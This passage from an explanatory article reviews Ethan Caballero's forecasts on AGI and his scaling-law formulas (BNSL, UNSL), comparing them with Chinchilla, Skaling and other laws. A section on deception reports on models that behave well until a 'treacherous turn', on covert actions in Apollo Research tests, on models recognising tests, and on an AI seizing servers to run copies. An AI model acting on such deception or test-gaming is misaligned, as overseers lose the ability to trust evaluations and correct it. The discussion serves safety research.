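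His forecast is most out of date on coding. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes "super-human coding assistants" that are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs. This is the first half of the host's scenario, and it came from models trained mainly on text and code rather than video. By Caballero's own reasoning, it should bring his dates forward, by an amount that depends on how much better software speeds up hardware. His definition of AGI also suggests earlier dates. It refers to most economically valuable work, much of which people do at a computer, so it is not obvious that AGI needs robotics. He gave both dates in spring 2022, however, so they are not evidence of what he expects now.

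Researchers still disagree about whether scaling up today's systems is enough. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* covers people who prefer other methods, including world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Caballero shared their doubts about text, but he expected scaling the same approach to work on video, at a much higher price.

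### Supercomputers and the fastest path

Caballero thought compute was the bottleneck, so AGI would go to "whoever has the best funding model for supercomputers", provided they were willing to spend the money on a single very large training run. He didn't think most organizations were. Kaplan had told him that Google and Amazon had at least ten times as much compute as OpenAI or Anthropic but divided it among many teams.

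He guessed that a government would eventually pay, for fear of losing its superpower status. In his half-joking scenario, the Beijing Academy of AI spends $40 billion training a model on all of YouTube. The model has 10^15 parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3. Kaplan then appears in the White House press room with a chart of straight lines and says the United States must do the same.

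Caballero also disagreed with Ajeya Cotra's influential report on AI timelines. As he described it, she multiplied the compute a dollar buys by the number of dollars people would spend, and arrived at a ceiling of about 10^12 times the compute of 2020, reached around 2070. Caballero objected that this counts chips that cannot work together. The parts of one large network must exchange data constantly during training, so the network needs a single machine, and the speed of the fastest supercomputer sets the limit. He saw little reason to go beyond 10^15 parameters in one model. After that, he imagined hundreds of such models competing in an open-ended simulation. Each would need fast connections only within itself, so scattered chips would be useful again.

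The funding argument has held up reasonably well, although companies rather than a government have led the way. Interconnects describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. There was some reason to expect the opposite in 2022, when Caballero noted that former Google employees had recently founded three language-model companies (Adept, Character and Inflection), each with more than $60 million. He quoted Leo Gao, a researcher then known for his work with EleutherAI, as joking that the world needed thousands of such startups so that nobody could afford the really big supercomputer.

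Caballero based his advice on safety on this picture of a race. When the host said that someone had spotted him asking for unsafe AGI as fast as possible, he denied it. He said he had meant that economic and military incentives select for the fastest path to AGI whether anyone likes it or not, so safety researchers should identify that path and reduce the "alignment tax" on it, meaning the extra cost, or loss of performance, of making a system safe. To do this, he said, they should work out which organization will have the best funding and get as many "weird alignment people" into it as they can.

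In slides for the 2023 ICLR conference, Caballero and colleagues make the same case more formally, arguing that "the only path that matters is the fastest path" because competition determines what people deploy. They add that the path to beneficial AGI can be found by identifying the method that scales best on all the downstream evaluations that matter at once, for alignment as well as capabilities. Methods that perform best at small scale often fall behind at large scale, so finding the right one early requires extrapolation. This need to extrapolate connects his views on AGI to his research on scaling laws. It also explains his complaint that many academic papers propose tricks that help on a small budget without checking whether they would still help a trillion-parameter model.

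Competition favours speed, but it does not follow that "the fastest path will happen no matter what". Competition is strong, but laws, export controls and agreements between rivals can change which path is fastest, or make a slower one more profitable. Caballero considered only an extreme version of this, the host's joke about using nuclear weapons to slow things down, and answered that the leaders would be powerful enough to deter an attack. He did not discuss the possibility that talented people who follow his advice and join the leading laboratory to make it safer may also make it faster. Even so, a cheaper safety method is useful under almost any view of the race, because a developer is more likely to adopt it.

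### Alignment as inverse scaling

Caballero's working definition of alignment, taken from Anthropic, is that models should be helpful, honest and harmless. He claims that "all alignment is inverse scaling problems", which he said triggers some people. Inverse scaling normally means that performance gets worse as models grow. When the host pointed this out, Caballero said he meant anything that does not improve steadily with compute, data and parameters, including measures that improve for a long time and then deteriorate. Downstream measures that do improve steadily are what people call capabilities.

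His two main examples are interpretability (how well people can understand what happens inside a model) and controllability. He acknowledged that models were becoming more interpretable at the time. Larger versions of CLIP, for example, formed concepts that made more sense to people. But he expected that people would eventually be unable to understand a model's concepts, just as dogs can't understand calculus. Controllability might likewise improve until models became superintelligent and then decline. He said that a benchmark that relies on prompting is already a crude test of controllability, because it measures whether a model follows the prompt.

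The claim is useful because it turns a vague worry into something researchers can plot. It also explains why he wanted a formula whose curve could change direction. Suppose some measure of unexplained behaviour falls with a slope of 0.3 on logarithmic axes up to a certain scale, then rises equally steeply. If a laboratory's largest model is at a tenth of that scale, a model 100 times larger would have the same amount of unexplained behaviour, but the laboratory would expect a quarter as much if it extrapolated from the earlier trend. BNSL can represent such a curve, though it could not predict a sharp turn in advance.

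The claim is less convincing as a description of all alignment. It is true by definition if "alignment" means whatever fails to improve steadily. If the word means helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the claim is empirical, and some of these qualities may well improve with scale. Caballero called interpretability and controllability "thought experiment things", and he predicts they will decline in models beyond any that existed when he spoke. The evidence on ordinary error is mildly against a lasting decline, since Lee and colleagues observed in 2025 that curves which start to get worse nearly always recover. But their curves measure performance on tasks with known answers, and a model's concepts could become harder for people to follow even while its answers improve.

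A steady improvement may also not be enough to reduce total harm. Suppose the share of a model's decisions that cause harm falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.1. Ten times the compute then cuts that share by about 21%. If people also hand the larger model ten times as many decisions, the number of harmful ones rises almost eightfold, even though nothing in this example scales inversely in Caballero's sense.

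Caballero himself raised the most serious difficulty, which is that plotting a curve requires choosing what to measure. He did not know what to measure for a deceptive AI, one that behaves well until it has the opportunity for a "treacherous turn". He credited Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, another machine learning researcher, with the point that measurement is the hard part. In the ICLR slides, the likely bottleneck is compute for capabilities and "data/measurement" for alignment. He saw two ways forward: counterintuitive thought experiments that suggest new tests and, as others had proposed, interpretability research that looks for the circuits responsible for deception.

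Later testing supports his caution. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?* discusses how Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tempted OpenAI's models into covert actions under varying pressure. One concern it raises is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested, which can change the model's behaviour and make test results less trustworthy. If larger models are better at recognizing tests, measured deception could fall with scale while deception outside the tests stayed the same or rose. An accurate extrapolation of the measured curve would then be falsely reassuring.

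In *Scaling Laws and Emergent Behaviors in Foundation Models*, Rish distinguishes "closed-box" from "open-box" prediction. Closed-box prediction uses only a system's past behaviour, as BNSL does, while open-box prediction also uses measurements from inside the network. Open-box prediction looks more promising for deception, because a model's intentions may be detectable inside the network even when its behaviour conceals them.

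### Whether scaling research speeds up dangerous capabilities

The host asked whether Caballero's work might do harm by helping developers build powerful systems sooner. Caballero said he understood the worry but that alignment could not progress without the same knowledge. If someone finds a method that prevents a model from getting worse on some safety measure, he argued, they need a formula for how the method scales to tell whether it will still work at a trillion parameters. Without such formulas, he said, much alignment work will turn out to be "contrived". Rish similarly says that predicting performance at scale helps researchers choose methods that will last and anticipate unsafe behaviour.

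The host replied that Kaplan or someone else would find the formulas anyway. Caballero doubted it, because researchers at Anthropic had just described downstream performance as unpredictable. But if nobody else was about to find the formula, publishing it gave capabilities researchers something they would not otherwise have had, which strengthens the original worry. His argument shows that safety research needs good forecasts, but not that it gains more from them than capabilities research does, and publishing is a good idea only if it does. The stakes seem modest here, since BNSL's advantage over simpler formulas has varied widely from test to test.

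### Deception and self-improvement

When asked in spring 2022 to place himself among Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, Caballero said he was closest to Christiano, an alignment researcher who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but does not think it inevitable. He said he was "definitely not" like Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people stop its development. He was also less optimistic than Altman, the head of OpenAI, because he thought "deceptive AI is probably gonna be really hard".

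In November the host objected that using BNSL to predict deception can require training many models close to the break, one of which might already be deceptive. Caballero found this plausible but said that the change "doesn't get dramatic until basically after the break has happened". That is true of sharp breaks, but wide breaks, which are easier to predict, take effect earlier. The method is therefore safest if the early effects are large enough to measure but too small to do damage, and nobody knows whether deception would develop that way.

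Caballero was less worried than the host about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. He did not expect "really, really fast recursive self improvement before a sinister stumble had happened", meaning a failed early attempt at deception that warns people. He argued that an AI would not deceive people perfectly the first time and that some humans would still be involved. Even the developers of a trillion-parameter model, he said, check on it every few days because the training run is so expensive. However, the problems he mentioned were memory errors and diverging runs, which are easy to see, and the same checks could easily miss a model that was deceiving its developers.

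He also said that software can improve suddenly, which he found "a little bit scary", but only up to a limit. Hardware has more room to improve, but its improvements would probably come later and gradually. He said an AI that took over many more servers could run more copies of itself but would not necessarily improve faster, because training across scattered machines was so inefficient that it would go no faster than on one server.

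Git Re-Basin, a 2022 technique, merges separately trained networks into one. Caballero said that if it worked as well as one could possibly hope, a great many people could train small models, release them and merge them, and the companies building large models would go bankrupt. Such success would also undercut his claim that AGI will go to whoever can pay for the largest supercomputer, and it would give an AI with access to scattered servers a way to train on them.

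Interconnects, with several more years of evidence, reaches a similar conclusion about speed, that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. This supports Caballero's doubts about sudden acceleration, but it is not evidence for or against his other prediction, that a failed deception will come early enough, and be obvious enough, to serve as a warning.

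## Google DeepMind and Unified Neural Scaling Laws, up to 2026

### The Google DeepMind affiliation

In 2022, Caballero said he wanted a student researcher post because it would give him access to more compute. This fit his view that safety researchers should work where there is the most compute. His X profile later listed Google DeepMind as a past affiliation, which is almost the only evidence of his time there. Neither he nor the company appears to have published his job title, his dates or what he worked on.

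His clearest link to the company is *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, which he posted in May 2026 with Priyank Jaini of Google DeepMind, Krueger and Rish. Much of the data came from Google researchers, including results from DeepMind's Chinchilla project and from image classifiers trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. However, the team got several of these datasets by writing to the researchers, which an outsider could also have done. The team's own experiments use very small networks. The paper therefore does not show that Caballero had access to large amounts of compute.

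### Why one variable is not enough

BNSL predicts what happens as one quantity grows. Developers choose several at once, including the number of parameters, the amount of data and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network. The earliest formula with more than one input that Caballero and his co-authors know of comes from Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, who published it in 2019:

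y = a + b₁·x₁^(−c₁) + b₂·x₂^(−c₂)

Here x₁ is the number of parameters, x₂ is the amount of training data and a is the floor. Suppose a is 0, b₁ and b₂ are both 1, and c₁ and c₂ are both 0.5. With x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 10,000, the error is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. A hundred times as much data lowers it only to 0.101, while a hundred times as many parameters lowers it to 0.02. Someone who had varied only the data would see the error level off near 0.1 without knowing that the number of parameters was the bottleneck.

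The Chinchilla paper uses the same formula, with the number of tokens processed in training as x₂. The formula treats the two inputs as independent, so an extra billion parameters lowers the error by the same amount however much data there is. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on a grid of about 400 language model runs and found that it fails across the whole grid, because extra parameters help more when there is more data.

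The formula also cannot predict rising error. Error can rise in practice, for example through overfitting, when a network trains for too long on a small dataset and memorizes it. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues added a third input, the number of distinct tokens in the dataset. In their formula, each further pass over the same data reduces error less than the one before, so error levels off with more training but never rises.

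Caballero's team argues generally for adding inputs because, in information theory, knowing more about a training run can never make its result more uncertain on average. This assumes that the relation between the inputs and the result is already known. When it has to be estimated from a limited number of runs, adding inputs also adds constants to estimate, which can make the predictions worse.

### Building up the formula

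UNSL starts from a many-variable version of BNSL:

K = b · ∏ᵢ xᵢ^(−cᵢ₀) · ∏ⱼ (1 + (∏ᵢ xᵢ^(cᵢⱼ) / dⱼ)^(1/|fⱼ|))^(−fⱼ)

The products over i run through the inputs, and the product over j runs through the breaks. With a single input, K can produce the same curves as BNSL with its floor removed. On logarithmic axes, a BNSL curve is a chain of straight segments, and K with two inputs is a surface made of planes. A hyperbreak is the fold where two planes meet.

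The j-th fold lies where ∏ᵢ xᵢ^(cᵢⱼ) = dⱼ, so its position depends on all the inputs together. For example, if a fold lies where x₁·x₂ = 1,000,000, it occurs at x₂ = 10,000 when x₁ = 100, and at x₂ = 1,000 when x₁ = 1,000. The constant fⱼ sets how sharp the fold is. When the team fixed fⱼ at 1 in one experiment, the formula fitted and extrapolated part of the surface badly.

The next step adds a separate broken power law for each input:

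R = K(x₁, …, xₘ) + K₁(x₁) + … + Kₘ(xₘ)

These are the bottleneck terms. If every input except the data becomes very large, the other terms shrink toward zero and the remaining error depends only on the data, as in the 2019 formula.

A power law goes to infinity as its inputs shrink, but an error rate cannot. On a test with ten equally likely answers, guessing gives an error of 0.9. UNSL imposes such a ceiling, a, by replacing R with 1/(1/R + 1/a). With a = 0.9, an R of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an R of 100 becomes 0.892. UNSL has several ceilings because different failures have different worst cases. For instance, an overfitted network can do much worse than guessing.

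The last step lets the error change direction. For example, if the error is y = 1/x + 0.01x, where x is something like the learning rate, it falls from 1.01 at x = 1 to 0.2 at x = 10, where the two terms are equal, and returns to 1.01 at x = 100. The first term represents learning too slowly, and the second represents steps so large that they undo the learning. If the second term also depends on another input, the best learning rate changes with that input. With y = 1/x + x/z, the best x is the square root of z, so raising z from 100 to 400 raises the best x from 10 to 20 and halves the lowest error to 0.1.

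A sum like this is a special case of a break. Factoring out 1/x gives y = (1/x)·(1 + x²/100), which is K with one break, f = −1 and d = 100. In the general formula, the sharpness of a turn can be adjusted independently, but in the sum the two slopes determine it. The team reports that every turnaround it observed, whether from overfitting or a badly chosen setting, seemed to follow the sum. UNSL therefore uses sums for turnarounds and keeps adjustable sharpness for other breaks.

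With one opposing term for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that the developer chooses before training), the whole formula is:

Q = 1/(1/R + 1/a₃) + H, where H = 1/(R′ + 1/a₄)

y = a₀ + 1/(1/(Q + O) + 1/a₂), where O = 1/(Q′ + 1/a₁)

H is the opposing term for hyperparameters, and O is the opposing term for overfitting. R′ and Q′ have the same structure as R and Q but their own constants. R′ and Q′ are inside reciprocals, so H and O grow as they shrink, up to the ceilings a₄ and a₁. Q′ contains a hyperparameter term too, which reflects the idea that a learning rate too high for useful learning also interferes with memorizing the data. The constant a₀ is the floor, and a₂ is the ceiling of the measure itself. For a measure with no upper bound, such as cross-entropy (the usual loss of a language model), a₂ is infinite and drops out.

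More than one hyperparameter term is rarely necessary. The team needed two only for a small network with very large initial weights. With a learning rate above 3 and more than 100 steps, its loss settled at about 2.3, the level of random guessing among ten classes. With a learning rate far above 20 and about one step, the loss went much higher.

Researchers can also use a fitted UNSL to decide how to allocate a fixed amount of compute. The best design is the one where a 1% increase in parameters would reduce the error by as much as a 1% increase in training steps, and where no small change in the learning rate would reduce the error.

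### Tests against other formulas

The main comparison covers 23 image tasks and 9 language tasks. In the image tasks, a network pretrained on JFT-300M learns to recognize birds, cars or ImageNet categories from a few examples. The inputs are the pretraining dataset size and the number of training steps, plus the number of parameters in two tasks. The language data come from the Chinchilla project, Muennighoff and colleagues, and a 2024 study of two other types of language model. The language tasks measure ordinary loss, common-sense reasoning and performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

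UNSL extrapolated best on 14 of the 23 image tasks (60.87%) and on 8 of the 9 language tasks (88.89%). Only two of its five rivals were published formulas: the Chinchilla formula and the one from Muennighoff and colleagues. Neither was best on any task. The other three were reduced versions of UNSL that the team made for the comparison:

- A1 is K alone.
- A2 adds the bottleneck terms and the floor.
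- A3 adds the ceilings and the hyperparameter terms but leaves out overfitting.

The table shows the RMSLE on the three tasks with three inputs.

| Task | Muennighoff formula | A1 | A2 | A3 | UNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model loss | 0.0624 | 0.0200 | 0.0196 | 0.0149 | 0.0078 |
| Birds | 0.2650 | 0.0738 | 0.0651 | 0.0477 | 0.0403 |
| ImageNet | 0.2540 | 0.0461 | 0.0339 | 0.0220 | 0.0170 |

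Each added piece lowers the error on all three tasks. On language, UNSL's error is one-eighth of the Muennighoff formula's. This comparison is fair because Muennighoff and colleagues collected those data to develop their own formula. The image tasks are a much weaker test of the Muennighoff formula because they measure error rates, which can start near 95% when the pretraining dataset is small, and the formula has no upper limit on the error it predicts.

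On the image tasks with two inputs, UNSL was best in 12 of 21 cases and the reduced versions in the other nine (A3 in five, A1 and A2 in two each). For one network on the cars task, A3 had an error of 0.0230 and UNSL 0.0331. Some of UNSL's wins are effectively ties, such as 0.0189 against 0.0190 for one network on birds. Also on birds, two different networks have identical errors and margins of error for both A1 and the Muennighoff formula. This is probably a copying mistake, and it affects at most two of UNSL's wins. UNSL lost only one language task, common-sense reasoning with a recurrent network, where A2 had an error of 0.0115 and UNSL 0.0122.

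With enough breaks, A1, A2, A3 and UNSL can all approximate any smooth positive surface, so the team attributes UNSL's advantage to its structure. The best evidence for this is a test that varied the learning rate, the size of the initial weights and the number of training steps. The team compared UNSL with a version that had the same number of constants but lacked the opposing terms. UNSL and this version fitted the known points about equally well, with errors of 0.0349 and 0.0380, but UNSL predicted the held-out points much better, with an error of 0.0511 against 0.0809.

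These extrapolations are fairly short. The published code holds out every run in which any input is at least half its maximum. For one ImageNet task, it fits UNSL to runs of up to 187,000 steps and 100 million images, then predicts runs of up to 376,000 steps and 300 million images. A laboratory planning a large training run usually needs to predict much further ahead. The team also shows good predictions for reinforcement learning, for longer reasoning on a mathematics contest, and for changes in batch size, width and depth, but doesn't compare UNSL with any alternative in these cases.

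### Sparse parity and the limit of prediction

One longer extrapolation uses a task called sparse parity. The network receives 40 binary digits and must predict whether the sum of four of them is odd or even, without being told which four. Its error does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps, then drops. The team averaged more than 100 runs at each point. UNSL predicted the results accurately, including when more than one of its inputs was ten times larger at once.

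The team then repeated the noise-free check from the 2022 addition experiment and found much the same limit. Extrapolating past a hyperbreak is possible only if part of the region covered by the fitted points is close enough to the hyperbreak. The team does not specify how close it must be.

However, researchers can look for a fold along a surface in more places than they can look for a break on a single curve. In the earlier example, where the fold lies at x₁·x₂ = 1,000,000, a team could find it by training small networks for a long time, then use its position to predict how larger networks will perform. This prediction assumes that the same straight fold continues at larger scales, where nobody has measured it.

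### The number of constants

UNSL needs many constants. With three inputs, one break in each component and all the opposing terms switched on, the published code fits 102 of them, compared with seven in the Muennighoff formula and five in the Chinchilla formula. The three-input language dataset has 182 points in total, and the code holds some of those out.

In logarithms, K is a neural network with one hidden layer, and the team fits UNSL much as one would train such a network. It uses 20 random starting points, 20,000 optimization steps from each, and a penalty on large exponents. The penalty keeps the constants from varying freely, so the risk of overfitting is lower than one might expect with 102 constants. As with BNSL, the team sets aside some fitting points to choose the number of breaks, and it now uses them to choose the strength of the penalty too. The low errors on held-out data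 show that this method can work, but they don't show that the individual constants are reliable, because quite different sets of constants may fit almost equally well.

The team addresses the worry about data with another sparse parity experiment. They varied the number of fitting points from 9 to 900 and found that a small number was enough for accurate extrapolation. But sparse parity is an easy case, because the network never sees the same data twice and the scaling law does not have to model overfitting. Elsewhere, the team describes the same task well with one hyperbreak and a ceiling, which takes only eight constants for two inputs. The result does not show that a few points would be enough for noisy language model runs with repeated data.

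### Reception and rival formulas

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* lists no conference or journal, and there is no sign that it has passed peer review. Caballero shared it on Hugging Face, a site for models and papers, on 2 June 2026. Its page there has no discussion apart from an automated list of similar papers.

The only outside test of UNSL so far appears to be the robotics study by Zholus and colleagues, in which BNSL did better. On data from a real robot, UNSL's error was 0.0014, between those of BNSL and the usual power law with a floor. In simulation, its error was 0.0057, the largest of the four formulas. One possible reason is that UNSL put the floor in simulation at 0.046, which leaves far more room for improvement than the roughly 0.17 estimated by both BNSL and the most accurate formula.

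Zholus and colleagues tested only a reduced version of UNSL. It used one break, combined dataset size and training steps into a single input, and left out overfitting and hyperparameters, because their networks saw the data only once and they did not vary the settings. The comparison was also uneven, because they used UNSL to predict individual training runs from their size and data, but used the other formulas to predict error from compute alone. Still, even the reduced version has 19 constants, which they fitted to 47 points, and its results did not justify the extra complexity.

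The closest rival is the Skaling law from August 2026. Its last author, Kartik Ahuja, was also first author of the 2021 paper on the information bottleneck that he wrote with Caballero. Videau and colleagues take the Chinchilla formula and add one constant, k:

y = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor. When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With any other value of k, the effect of extra parameters depends on the amount of data.

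Videau and colleagues cite neither BNSL nor UNSL, but their formula is a special case of K plus a constant. Factoring out A/N^α gives (A/N^α)^k · (1 + (B/A)·N^α/D^β)^k, which is K with one hyperbreak and f = −k. The fold lies where the parameter and data terms are equal. The Skaling law therefore uses one of UNSL's main ideas, a fold whose position depends on both inputs, and has only six constants.

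On a grid of 134 language models trained for the study, the Skaling law's average error on the largest held-out runs was 0.70%, against 5.17% for the Chinchilla formula and 3.98% for Farseer, a nine-constant formula from 2025. When it was fitted only to small models and short training runs, at about a fifth of the compute, its error was 1.15%, against 14.63% for the Chinchilla formula. On Farseer's own data, the three formulas had similar errors on the largest runs, between 2.31% and 2.46%, but the Skaling law was clearly more accurate on more moderate extrapolations.

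The choice of formula affects what a laboratory would build. On Farseer's data, the Skaling law implies that the number of tokens per parameter should fall as compute grows, while the Chinchilla formula implies that it should stay nearly constant. At ten times the compute of the largest runs, the ratios they imply differ by a factor of about ten. On the team's own grid, the Skaling law instead implies more tokens per parameter as compute grows, so the direction of the trend depends on the data and the type of model.

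The results on the Chinchilla project's own measurements are harder to reconcile. Videau and colleagues found that k was much closer to 1 and that the Skaling law was about as accurate as the Chinchilla formula. Caballero's team reports an error of 0.0038 for UNSL on Chinchilla loss data, against 0.0172 for the Chinchilla formula. The two teams may have held out different runs, or UNSL's extra terms may capture something that a single fold misses. UNSL also covers overfitting and hyperparameters, which the Skaling law leaves out. For a laboratory that trains on each token once with well-chosen settings, the simpler Skaling law is easier to fit and has stronger evidence, but nobody appears to have compared it directly with UNSL on the same data.
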